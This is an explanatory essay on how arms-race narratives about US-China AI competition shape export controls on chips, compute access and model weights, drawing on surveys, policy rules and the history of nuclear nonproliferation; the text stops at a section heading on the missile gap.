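# Arms-race narratives and AI nonproliferation: how talk of a technology race shapes export controls

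## What is an arms-race narrative, and what would AI nonproliferation restrict?

An arms-race narrative is an account, accurate or not, of technology development as a contest between rival states that one of them must win. In artificial intelligence the rivals are usually the United States and China. An article in Lawfare gives American examples. Vice President JD Vance worried that pausing for safety could leave everyone "enslaved" to Chinese-run AI. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth argued that in military AI "speed wins", and that moving too slowly is a bigger risk than fielding systems whose goals do not quite match their operators'. Senator Ted Cruz, announcing a hearing in May 2025, said the way to beat China was to out-innovate it rather than burden developers.

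AI nonproliferation is policy meant to keep dangerous AI capabilities, or the inputs needed to build them, from spreading to more actors. Its main instrument is the export control, which legally requires exporters to get a government licence before sending listed goods, software or knowledge to foreign countries or persons. A government that believes it is in a race has a reason to withhold what its rival needs, but it may also have a reason to sell, depending on what it thinks the race is about.

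### Arms races and technology races

In the strict sense, an arms race is a military build-up in which each side expands its capability in response to the other. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), the defence analyst Paul Scharre tested the label on AI using a definition that the political scientist Michael Wallace published in 1979. Wallace's definition requires nations with roughly comparable capabilities and heavily interdependent foreign and defence policies, whose military spending grows abnormally fast at the same time because of their rivalry. According to Wallace, defence budgets historically grew by 4 to 5 percent a year in real terms, but in an arms race they grow by more than 10 percent, sometimes by 20 or 25. Under this definition, a state that merely modernises its forces is not in an arms race, even if it has a particular rival in mind.

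Scharre grants that the United States and China arguably qualify as a pair, but he argues that their spending does not fit the label "arms race". Bloomberg Government estimated that the US military spent $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 percent of a budget of over $700 billion. That figure covers one country in one year, while Wallace's test concerns growth in at least two countries, and Scharre gives no figure for China. Still, if the Pentagon had doubled its AI spending in a single year, its whole budget would have grown by less than one percent. In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre put the share at roughly 1 percent and described the contest as one over which military can adopt the technology.

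He also objects, more basically, that AI is not a weapon. He classes it as a general-purpose technology, like electricity or the internal combustion engine, with uses in almost every industry. Private firms make most of the investment, and most of what they build is not for military use. Including their investment in the total would make it look more like a race, though less like an arms race.

Scharre does think that nations may be in a technology race, a contest to develop and adopt AI across the whole economy, and he takes its stakes seriously. Between 1830 and 1890, Britain and Germany, which industrialised early, more than doubled their national product per head, while Russia's grew by 7 percent. The early industrialisers later turned that wealth into military power. But winning a technology race is harder to define than winning an arms race. In *AI and Arms Races*, the Center for European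 Policy Analysis (CEPA) treats company revenue and market share as the most reliable measures, because profit drives the leading firms. It also warns that carefully chosen statistics can support almost any story about who is ahead.

Keeping a component from a rival looks like a gain if the race is military, but it can look like a lost customer if the race is for adoption and market share. A narrative can describe either kind of race, blend them, or announce one that has not begun. In 2018 Michael Griffin, then a US Under Secretary of Defense, called for more investment, arguing that there might be an AI arms race but the United States was not yet in it. In 2015 a group of AI researchers had used the same phrase in an open letter to warn governments against autonomous weapons.

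The rivalry can be dangerous even if "arms race" is the wrong label for it. Scharre prefers the term security dilemma, which the political scientist Robert Jervis defined in 1978 as a situation in which the steps one state takes to become more secure make others less secure. This can happen even at ordinary levels of spending. Whether the United States and China are racing, whether belief in a race changed a decision, and whether that decision achieved its aim are separate questions.

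### One chip licence, three possible aims

A government could have any of three aims in requiring a licence to export the Nvidia H200, an advanced chip for training and running AI models.

- Nonproliferation: keeping the chip from dangerous actors everywhere. Officials look at what the buyer would do with it. They refuse a terrorist group's front company in any country, and they could in principle approve a hospital in Shanghai.
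- Strategic denial: withholding a technology from one named rival in order to keep a lead over it. Officials refuse the Shanghai hospital because it is in China, and they worry about buyers elsewhere mainly as possible resellers.
- Steering trade: deciding who buys from whom. Officials might put domestic customers first, or approve sales abroad so that foreign firms come to depend on American suppliers. The belief that a country wins the race by selling widely in this way is the market-share argument.

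In arms control, by contrast, rivals agree to limit themselves, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in their treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Applied to the H200, arms control would mean that the United States accepted a limit on its own chips in return for China accepting one too. A licence requirement needs no such agreement, because a government imposes it on its own exporters.

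Actual rules tend to mix these aims. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), eased the licensing of H200-class chips for China. BIS is the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces most controls on dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses. The stated purpose of the revision was to maintain American technological superiority. The buyer must screen its own customers so that prohibited parties cannot use the chips remotely, which fits the aim of nonproliferation. License applications for Chinese-headquartered firms outside China will still probably be refused, which looks like denial. The exporter may ship to China no more than half the volume it ships to US customers and must certify that no American order will be delayed. These two conditions are trade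 management.

Official reasons do not settle which aim export controls serve. When the Biden administration issued its AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, it cited malicious actors and chemical and biological weapons, as reported in FedScoop's *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips*, while Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo spoke of foreign adversaries and of sharing benefits with partner countries. In October 2026, China's commerce ministry defended its own draft controls on AI technology purely in nonproliferation terms, citing the danger of non-state and malicious actors acquiring AI that writes harmful code, according to *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* in the state-run Global Times. *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), in the newsletter ChinaTalk, instead describes the catalogue that the draft would extend as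 a list of technologies whose production China dominates and can use as leverage. Whom a government refuses, and on what terms it approves others, is usually better evidence of its aim than its official reasons.

### How an export control works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises BIS to list items and to require licences to export them, re-export them from one foreign country to another, or transfer them within a foreign country. Entries for chips are based on performance. The January 2026 rule covers chips with a "total processing performance" (TPP), the rules' measure of computing speed, below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

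Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025) explains that US jurisdiction covers certain foreign-made items that are the "direct product" of US technology or equipment, as well as goods made in America. A factory abroad can therefore need a US licence to ship its own products.

Officials review licence applications either under a presumption of denial, which means they refuse by default, or case by case, on the facts of each application. To get case-by-case review for an H200, an exporter must submit supply figures, name remote users from China and seven other jurisdictions, and have an independent American laboratory test a sample of the chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security expected about 100 more applications a year after the change to case-by-case review, because firms are more likely to apply when refusal is not the default. A licence requirement with a presumption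 of denial is therefore close to a ban, but officials can loosen it considerably by changing how they review applications, without removing anything from the control list.

An export can also happen without anything crossing a border. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed exports* page defines a deemed export as the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. A briefing or site visit can be enough, and the law treats the release as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, according to Boston College's compliance guide, *Key Definitions*. If a chip company in California shows controlled design files to a Chinese engineer on a temporary visa, it has exported them to China. The requirement does not apply to permanent residents of the United States.

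A country's licensing rules bind only the suppliers it can reach. Supplier states therefore coordinate through multilateral regimes such as the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose members agree on common lists of arms and dual-use goods and apply them through national law. They are trying to limit foreign availability, the degree to which a buyer can get an equivalent product from a supplier outside the control. When foreign availability is high, refusing a licence deprives the exporter of a sale but denies the buyer very little. US rules on supercomputer and chip-making uses make some allowance for this by providing for case-by-case review when an uncontrolled foreign-made item does the same job. Controls are most effective at a chokepoint, a stage of the supply chain with so few suppliers that restricting them restricts everyone downstream.

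### What governments can control in AI

The most tangible target is compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models, which depends on the number of chips and the performance of each. According to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), exporters needed licences to send advanced chips to about 40 countries, and to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere, before a new rule in November 2026 added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) covered both chips and the machines that make them. Controlling the machines can slow a rival's efforts to make its own substitutes, and so affect foreign availability in later years.

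A company can also rent chips in someone else's data centre. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS used to advise that selling computing capacity was not an export, since the provider ships nothing to the user. The November 2026 rule departed from that advice by requiring exporters to get a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know will give Chinese-headquartered companies access to more than 12 million TPP. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports this threshold, which equals the combined performance of about 570 chips at the January rule's ceiling of 21,000 TPP.

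Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone with a copy can run the model. The Diffusion Rule required a worldwide licence for the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It exempted open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, and any closed model less powerful than the most powerful open-weight model. The second exemption built foreign availability into the definition of the controlled item, so each stronger open release would have narrowed the control. When BIS issued the rule, it believed that no existing model met the criteria. The government later declined to enforce the rule, and the November 2026 rule removed the control on weights (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026).

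China was moving the other way. Its October draft would restrict exports of core technology for large models, according to Shivam's *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (2026). The thresholds include the same 10^26 operations and a size of two trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up a model's weights. The draft would not restrict access through websites and programming interfaces. Deploying a covered model on servers abroad would count as an export, but companies using their own overseas infrastructure could qualify for automatic licences, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

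The last item on the list, access to a finished model, is the least settled in law. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, without a licence. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter, quoted in Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, expressly included deemed exports, so the order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the company switched both models off for every customer. It believed that the government was reacting to a reported way around Fable 5's safeguards. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order the first known American use of export controls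 against a particular frontier model. Zafar's *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (2026) reports that the department had lifted the restriction by 1 July, still without explaining it. The order singled out no country, which fits nonproliferation better than denial, but Lutnick's letter cited laws aimed at adversaries' military intelligence.

### Why the vocabulary is nuclear

The AI debate borrowed the terms "nonproliferation" and "arms race" from the Cold War. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), Sophia Hatz traces the appeal of comparing AI to nuclear technology to several similarities. Both technologies came out of scientific breakthroughs, both have civilian and military uses, and people fear that either could cause society-wide harm. American competition with China also reminds people of the rivalry with the Soviet Union. Nuclear policy also offers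 existing institutions to copy. In 2023, the leaders of OpenAI proposed an international AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities.

Hatz searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the open web for English-language works that draw lessons for governing AI from the nuclear case, then followed up their reference lists. She kept 43 works and sorted them into four problem areas: the early development of a transformative technology, international security strategy, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation. The works range from histories of physicists' attempts at secrecy in the 1930s and 1940s to studies of how nuclear liability law might apply to AI accidents. Their authors tend to agree with Scharre about the arms-race label, though several see a possible arms race within military applications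 of AI.

Her central finding is that the analogy can be useful even where the technologies differ. Analysts can use concepts from nuclear strategy, such as deterrence, to state exactly how AI differs from the nuclear case. The analogy's failures also serve as warnings. Many of the works on an "IAEA for AI", for example, conclude that inspectors would struggle to monitor privately owned software that changes quickly. Finally, the radical proposals of the 1940s, when governments seriously discussed international control of atomic energy, make bold ideas about AI easier to raise.

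This is a reasonable defence of the scholarship, but the sample limits how far it goes. Hatz selected works written to draw lessons from the nuclear case and left out those that discussed the analogy without engaging closely with nuclear history or theory. Her review can therefore show what careful authors learn from the comparison, but not that nuclear history teaches more than some other precedent would, or that a minister who uses the word "proliferation" has learned anything from it.

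The comparison that matters most for export controls is between chips and uranium. Sastry and colleagues, whose 2024 work on governing compute is in Hatz's sample, borrow the logic of controlling a scarce physical input, because chips are tangible and come from a concentrated supply chain. They also say the parallel is limited, because chips emit no radiation, which would make them harder for inspectors to detect, and because the release of model weights has no nuclear equivalent. Someone who copies a model's weights has the finished model and needs only enough chips to run it, whereas a state that steals a bomb design still has to obtain the uranium.

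## How can talk of a race change a decision about controls?

An official deciding whether to restrict an export has to weigh the fairly certain loss of a sale against a danger that is hard to measure. Believing that the country is in a race can change which facts seem relevant to the official, which losses seem bearable and whose advice seems sound, even if the official has learned nothing new about the buyer or the product.

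### How the narrative works on a decision

Most arguments for trade assume that a sale is good if it benefits both sides, but in a race it matters who benefits more. Suppose a Chinese laboratory buys American chips that save it a year of work, and the seller spends the revenue on research that saves American laboratories six months. Both countries are further along, but an official who thinks of AI as a race will see a loss of six months. Ordinary citizens may reason similarly. Schweinberger (2022) ran parallel survey experiments in China and the United States on support for trade and other economic cooperation. The results fit the idea that people in a declining power worry more about unequal gains than people in a rising one, and so are more critical of cooperation.

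The same official will probably accept higher costs. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the tech industry, pointed out in 2025 that chip controls close off a huge market for American hardware companies. That would be a strong objection in ordinary trade policy, but in a race the lost revenue looks more like defence spending, which few people expect to make a profit.

Talk of a race can also shift the burden of proof. Normally, someone who wants to restrict trade has to show that the trade does harm. If everyone involved believes in the race, the person who would allow a sale may have to show that it is harmless, which is nearly impossible for a general-purpose chip. A presumption of denial writes this reversal into the licensing rules. The burden falls on whoever seems to be helping the rival, so in domestic regulation it tends to fall on the people who want restrictions.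 After President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI in January 2025, his adviser David Sacks complained that the order had hamstrung American companies "without asking whether China would do the same", as quoted in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes officials and AI firms making this argument repeatedly and calls the outcome a "Regulation Sacrifice".

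Talk of a race also brings together people who want different things. A defence official may want to weaken the Chinese military, a safety researcher may want fewer laboratories to be able to build dangerous systems, and a contractor may want a larger Pentagon budget. All three can support a policy for beating China without agreeing on its purpose. Transformer, a publication that covers AI policy, cites WIRED reporting that traces the work behind the Biden administration's chip controls to a few officials. One of them, Jason Matheny, had studied risks to human survival at Oxford and worked for the National Security Commission on AI. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, called the general method an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". But such a coalition may not hold together if a proposal would also restrict American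 laboratories, since only some of its members want that.

Finally, talk of a race makes agreement with the rival look naive. In spring 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders called for international cooperation on AI regulation at a panel with two Chinese scientists, and conservatives attacked him for "schmoozing" with Chinese officials. Something similar can happen in China. Samm Sacks was in Shanghai in 2025 when the White House published its AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant at a meeting there said this made life very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. Officials who have ruled out agreement are left with measures their government can take alone, and export controls are among the most readily available.

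### Strategic denial and the market-share argument

Whether a government that believes in the race withholds chips or sells them depends largely on where it thinks the race ends.

According to Transformer, three ideas became popular in Washington during the Biden years. They were that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was close, that it would arrive suddenly, and that the first country to have it would gain a lasting advantage. AGI means roughly a system that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. The reasoning behind strategic denial is that if all three ideas are true, delaying a rival by a year could decide the contest, and a lost chip sale is trivial by comparison.

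Several of Trump's officials rejected the first idea. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction. The market-share argument is that, without a finish line, delaying a rival by a year is worth less, and the winner is the country whose products everyone else uses. For David Sacks, victory meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack". He would rather have Chinese AI systems run on American chips than give China every reason to develop its own. Nvidia, which sells the chips, likewise argued that America wins by sharing its technology with the world.

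Each version depends on a factual claim that talk of a race cannot prove or disprove. Strategic denial works only if the rival cannot make or buy a good substitute before the lead produces the expected benefit. The market-share argument works only if customers stay dependent, and in particular if China would put less effort into its own chips when it could buy American ones.

The two versions also divide the industry. The AI Now Institute argues that race talk used to help tech companies generally, mostly by fending off regulation, but became a "double-edged sword" when governments began using it to justify export controls. Nvidia and Oracle were deeply unhappy with the restrictions. Nvidia has since promoted what it calls "sovereign AI", in which each country builds AI with its own infrastructure, data and workforce. This would create many more buyers of chips.

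### Evidence that the framing matters

It is easy to show that people talk about AI as a race, and much harder to show that the talk changes anyone's mind.

*Mainframes*, a study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), searched more than 4,000 English-language articles published between 2012 and 2019 by Reuters, Defense One and Foreign Affairs. It looked for any description of AI development as a contest between two or more actors, including companies, in phrases ranging from "arms race" to "battle for talent". It then classified the purpose of each reference as motivation (arguing for a change), explanation (describing the world) or critique (questioning the contest framing itself).

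The number of articles with the competition frame grew over the period, but their share of all AI articles peaked in 2015. Most used the frame to explain, though using it to motivate or critique became more common. The people who most often used it to motivate came from the tech sector, the Senate and the Department of Defense in the United States, and from the French and Russian governments abroad. A 2021 CSET follow-up searched more than seven million articles from 2012 to 2020 and compared four frames: competition, killer robots, an economic gold rush and a world without work. Competition was the most common. These studies identify who was trying to persuade, but not whether they succeeded, and both cover periods that ended before the main chip controls began.

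Experiments can test persuasion directly. The best-known early one belongs to a survey of 2,000 Americans that Zhang and Dafoe, in *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, used to study attitudes to AI. As GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes it, every respondent first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some then read one of three short news articles:

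- a nationalist message, with a quotation from a senior National Security Council official, that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China
- a warning, with a quotation from Elon Musk, that the race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war
- the same warning, with a quotation from Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of all people

Respondents then said whether the United States should invest more in military AI even if this worsened the race, and whether it should work hard to cooperate with China even if this meant giving up some advantages. The nationalist article had no clear effect on their answers. Only the version with Musk's warning did, lowering agreement with military investment by 27 percent. Many people saw no conflict between the two policies: the correlation between their answers was close to zero (-0.05).

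The null result is only limited evidence against the power of race talk, because the control group had also read that an arms race was beginning. The experiment therefore tested the effect of adding a nationalist message to a race frame, not the effect of the race frame itself. Oddly, two articles with the same warning about war had different effects. The quotations may explain the difference, or it may be chance.

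Singer (2024), in *Public Opinion and National Security*, addressed export controls more directly. In May and June 2024 he surveyed 2,501 people in Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, and told some of them about Chinese or American efforts to catch up. He then asked whether they would accept a 10 percent rise in the cost of living in return for export controls that preserved Taiwan's lead. Information about Chinese competition raised willingness to accept the rise by about 7 percent on average, while information about American competition had no such effect. People therefore responded to competition from an adversary rather than to competition in general, as the mechanism about costs would predict.

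The effect appeared among supporters of the governing Democratic Progressive Party but not among supporters of the two opposition parties. Supporters of the Kuomintang, the main opposition party, were 27 percent less likely than the governing party's supporters to accept the higher cost of living in the first place. Taiwan is also an unusual case because China threatens it militarily and chips are central to its economy, so Americans might respond less strongly.

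Neither experiment involved people who make policy. *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) reports one that did, in which the researchers and an AI think tank emailed more than 7,300 US state legislative offices. Some emails told a story about AI, some gave expert information, and the control emails only described the organisation. Compared with the control emails, stories raised engagement by 34 percent and expert information raised it by 28 percent. But an ethical framing of AI attracted as much engagement as an economic one, and the researchers' own summary for LSE, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024), adds that this held for both parties. So legislators do respond to stories, but not especially to arguments about competitiveness. The experiment did not test a military race, and state legislators do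 not decide on export licences.

Work from 2025 and 2026 consists mostly of opinion surveys, which record what people think but don't test what changed their minds. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 72 percent of 2,000 Americans rated the importance of US leadership in AI at 6 or more out of 10. People who knew more about AI cared more about American leadership, but they were no more or less worried about Chinese leadership. RAND infers that the worry comes from views about China in general. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) worded its question differently and found that a smaller share, 43 percent, called US leadership extremely or very important.

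The RAND data also suggest that the public will still consider cooperation despite rivalry. Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, asked the same 2,000 people whom they would trust most to manage and operate very capable AI systems. "None of the above" was the most popular single answer. But among those who chose a real option, more than half picked either a multinational or a public-private partnership, and people who valued American leadership highly were more likely to choose a multinational one. People concerned about Chinese dominance tended to prefer the US government or private firms. Fear of China, rather than a wish to lead, seems to push people towards national control.

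In two polls from 2026, Americans supported both restrictions that would hurt China and restrictions that might help it. AI Policy Institute's *Bipartisan Majorities Back Three AI Chip Security Bills, New AIPI Poll Finds* reports that 63 percent supported and 14 percent opposed a bill that would require allies to match American controls on chipmaking equipment for China. The institute is an advocacy group, and its director concludes that voters put security before commerce when the two seem to compete. In Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, most voters preferred stricter AI rules even if these might give China the lead. A general wariness of AI would explain both results, while a determination to win the race explains only the first.

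The experimental evidence is thin. Singer's result supports one mechanism in one unusual place, and the American results are weak or concern something else. None of these experiments randomly exposed people, let alone the officials who write American chip controls, to race talk and then measured their support for those controls. Evidence that the narrative matters must therefore come mostly from what officials said and did, and in what order.

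### Who promotes the narrative, and what they gain

A May 2026 article in Transformer argues that tech companies have used the idea of a race with China to win contracts, fend off regulation and attract investment. The article draws largely on a then-forthcoming paper that its author wrote with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Shakeel Hashim and Coleman Snell.

Sam Altman of OpenAI reportedly warned American intelligence officials in 2017 about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, warned a congressional subcommittee that China was outspending the United States on AI by three to one. Scale received a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022. In its comments on the government's AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times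 and invoked it for every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data.

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of Senate hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024, also describes how industry witnesses linked light regulation to American values and national rivalry, and how several senators then took up the theme. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) compares the industry's lobbying to earlier cases in which groups with inside information and a stake in competitive policies exaggerated foreign threats. It quotes Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that the story of China racing to superintelligence and lasting dominance was constructed almost entirely by US-associated actors. His claim is only about that goal, and a country can compete hard in AI without pursuing it.

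These examples show motive and opportunity, but they do not show that the argument had an effect. The Pentagon might have bought the same services from Scale without it, and the senators may already have believed in the race before the witnesses spoke.

The article also discloses its own ties. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophic risks. It also funds the Tarbell Center, where the article's author is a resident journalist, and once gave OpenAI $30 million. It has funded CSET and RAND too, whose research on race framing appears above and which the article lists among the organisations that apparently shaped Biden's policy on China. The publication's main funder is therefore involved in the events the article describes.

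A contractor who profits from warnings about China may still be right about China, and the article grants that some advocates are sincere and have legitimate concerns. There are also financial interests on the other side, since Nvidia profits when officials believe that controls are misguided. Disqualifying everyone with a stake would leave hardly any expert witnesses. A speaker's interest is a good reason to check a claim against independent evidence, but it doesn't show that the claim is false.

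### Rival explanations

Governments might tighten or loosen controls for reasons that have little to do with race talk. Capabilities change, for example when a product gains a military use or a foreign supplier starts selling an equivalent. Exporters also lobby, and the Information Technology Industry Council, which represents companies including Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, has opposed stronger chip controls. Agencies have their own interests too. A defence ministry will be blamed if it approves a harmful sale, while a trade ministry hears from the companies that lost business. If agency interests drive policy, it should change when authority over licences moves between agencies or when new officials take over.

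Kot (2025), in *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, a master's thesis at Oxford, argues that American controls follow "distinguishability", the ease with which Washington can tell China's civilian uses of a technology from its military ones. Distinguishability depends partly on the technology, but also on how far the state can direct private firms and how closely civilian and military industry are connected. If a government can order a phone company to hand its chips to the army, a foreign licensing officer learns little from knowing that the buyer makes phones.

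Kot traces this through American policy since the 1990s. For years the United States approved dual-use exports to China for civilian purposes and refused those that would directly and significantly strengthen its military. To apply that policy, officials had to tell civilian buyers from military ones. They found this harder as the Chinese state tightened its hold on business and brought civilian and military industry together, especially under Xi Jinping. They moved from targeting particular users to restricting advanced technologies for the whole country. In Kot's account, the controls helped escalate the competition, so some of the race may be a result of the controls rather than their cause.

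Kot warns that his theory rests on a single case. It is also hard to separate from the arms-race narrative. In his theory, decisions about controls depend on whether officials *believe* they can tell civilian firms from military ones, and officials who already see China as a rival will probably look harder for military connections and find more of them. A good test would need evidence about Chinese industry from sources other than the American officials who wanted the controls.

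The explanations differ in what they predict:

| Explanation | Controls tighten when | Controls loosen when |
|---|---|---|
| Arms-race narrative: strategic denial | Officials come to believe in a race that a short lead could decide, even if the rival's capabilities have not changed | The sense of rivalry fades |
| Arms-race narrative: market-share argument | Officials stop believing that sales make foreign buyers dependent | Officials fear that other suppliers will win the customers, even if rivalry is intense |
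| Changes in capability | A product gains a serious military use, or the rival gets close to one | The rival can make an equivalent or buy one elsewhere |
| Commercial lobbying | Exporters have few foreign sales to lose | Exporters with large foreign sales organise against the rules |
| Bureaucratic interest | Security agencies gain authority over licences | Trade agencies gain authority over licences |
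| Distinguishability (Kot) | Officials can no longer tell civilian buyers from military ones | Inspections or changes in the rival's economy make the difference clearer |

The arms-race narrative can account for almost any decision after the fact, because its two versions support opposite decisions. It explains a decision only if there is evidence of which version officials believed before they made it.

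The explanations can also work together. The Chinese company DeepSeek's release of its R1 model in January 2025 showed a real change in capability and prompted fresh calls for deregulation in the United States. The model's abilities did not determine that response, since someone who believed in strategic denial could have taken the same release as a reason to tighten chip controls. The most useful historical cases are therefore those in which the explanations imply different policies, such as a period when rivalry stayed intense while foreign products improved and exporters lobbied for looser rules.

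## Did the nuclear arms race restrict nuclear technology or spread it?

The nuclear arms race both restricted nuclear technology and spread it. In 1946 the United States tried to keep the technology from every other country, including Britain, its closest wartime ally. By 1955 it was signing agreements to help other countries build reactors, even though its rivalry with the Soviet Union had deepened. In 1968 the two rivals sponsored a treaty to stop more states from getting the bomb. Officials believed they were in a race throughout this period, so that belief alone cannot explain why policy changed direction twice.

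### From a race with Germany to an American monopoly

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, began as a race. Physicists who had fled Europe warned in 1939 that Germany, where chemists had just discovered nuclear fission, might build a bomb first. The German army concluded in 1942 that a bomb would come too late for the war, and the German project stayed small. An American intelligence mission worked this out in late 1944 from papers it captured in Strasbourg, but the Manhattan Project carried on.

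Fear of a German bomb made the Americans secretive, but it also led them to pool their work with Britain and Canada, which could help them finish sooner. Germany's defeat removed that reason for sharing. Gheorghe (2019) writes in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* that leaders in Washington now thought the United States should be the only country with nuclear weapons. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the government control of nuclear materials and forbade exchanging information with any country on industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress was satisfied that safeguards existed. Congress made no exception for Britain, which had merged much of its bomb project into the American one in 1943.

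International control was the main alternative. In June 1946, while Congress was still debating the bill, the American delegate Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority own or manage all dangerous nuclear activities. No country could veto the punishment of violators, and the United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first, and it would not surrender its veto. In the magazine Asterisk, Carl Robichaud, who funds work on nuclear risk, says the plan failed partly because neither Truman nor Stalin saw the bomb mainly as a common threat. He quotes the Soviet diplomat Andrei Gromyko, who was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, because Stalin understood that Truman would keep his.

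The value of the American nuclear monopoly depended on how long it would last. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran American wartime science, wrote in 1944 that a capable country could catch up in three or four years. General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union might need twenty. According to Asterisk, a 1949 US intelligence report gave mid-1953 as the most likely date for a Soviet bomb and 1950 as the earliest. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and Britain tested one in October 1952.

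The Act could have done little to stop the Soviet Union, which had its own scientists, spies inside the Manhattan Project, captured German scientists and facilities, and, as Gheorghe notes, centrifuge technology from Sweden. But it forced Britain to repeat work that British scientists had already helped to do. Offending an ally was worth it if the monopoly would last twenty years, as Groves predicted, but not if it would last only three or four.

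### Atoms for Peace and the Indian bomb

By the early 1950s Britain, Canada, France, Norway and Sweden knew enough to build reactors and had few reservations about selling them, so the United States could no longer prevent a sale by refusing to export. In December 1953 President Eisenhower announced Atoms for Peace, which offered nuclear assistance to countries that agreed to forgo the bomb. Congress amended the 1946 Atomic Energy Act the next year to permit this. The Soviet Union soon started a similar programme, the Peaceful Atom.

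American officials hoped that supplying a country's reactors would let them set conditions and see what the buyer was doing. They also wanted the sale to give them, and not Moscow, influence over the buyer. This was an early version of the market-share argument for exporting chips. In 1957 the superpowers helped set up the IAEA to check that countries used such exports peacefully, but it had little authority. The Soviet Union and its allies refused to open their own facilities to inspectors, arguing that Western powers might exploit the information.

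India used the rivalry skilfully. Homi Bhabha, the head of its atomic energy commission, would consider help from anyone who attached no political conditions. In July 1955, while the Americans were arranging to set up a research reactor near Bombay, he accepted an invitation to Moscow, and the Indians would not say afterwards whether they had made a deal. The Soviet leaders Nikita Khrushchev and Nikolai Bulganin visited India that November, and Moscow then proposed nuclear cooperation. Indian officials made sure the Americans heard about the benefits Moscow was offering.

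In 1956 India completed a deal for a Canadian research reactor called CIRUS. The United States supplied ten tons of heavy water, which allows a reactor to run on natural uranium. An American firm, Vitro International, helped design India's first reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel. According to a 1977 study that Gheorghe cites, the firm apparently did not need an American licence for this work. India produced its first plutonium in 1964, and the Canadian reactor and American reprocessing technology were essential to making the plutonium for its nuclear test of May 1974.

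Competition with Moscow was therefore one cause of the exports that made India's test possible. But Western allies also competed with each other to supply India, and the Soviet threat does not explain that rivalry. British officials feared they were "running a bad third to the French and the Americans" there, and in 1955 Britain supplied the designs for India's first research reactor.

Gheorghe attributes India's desire for a bomb mainly to alarm at China's nuclear test in 1964, not to the technology itself. Experts still disagree about how far civilian programmes encourage proliferation. Victor Gilinsky, a former US nuclear regulator, called them "the quickest, cheapest, and least risky route to nuclear weapons". Miller (2022) disagrees in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*. He grants that such programmes bring technical skill, but argues that they also make a secret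 weapons programme easier to detect and give a country more to lose from sanctions. India's case shows that civilian exports can lead to a bomb, but one case is not enough to estimate how often this happens.

### The missile gap

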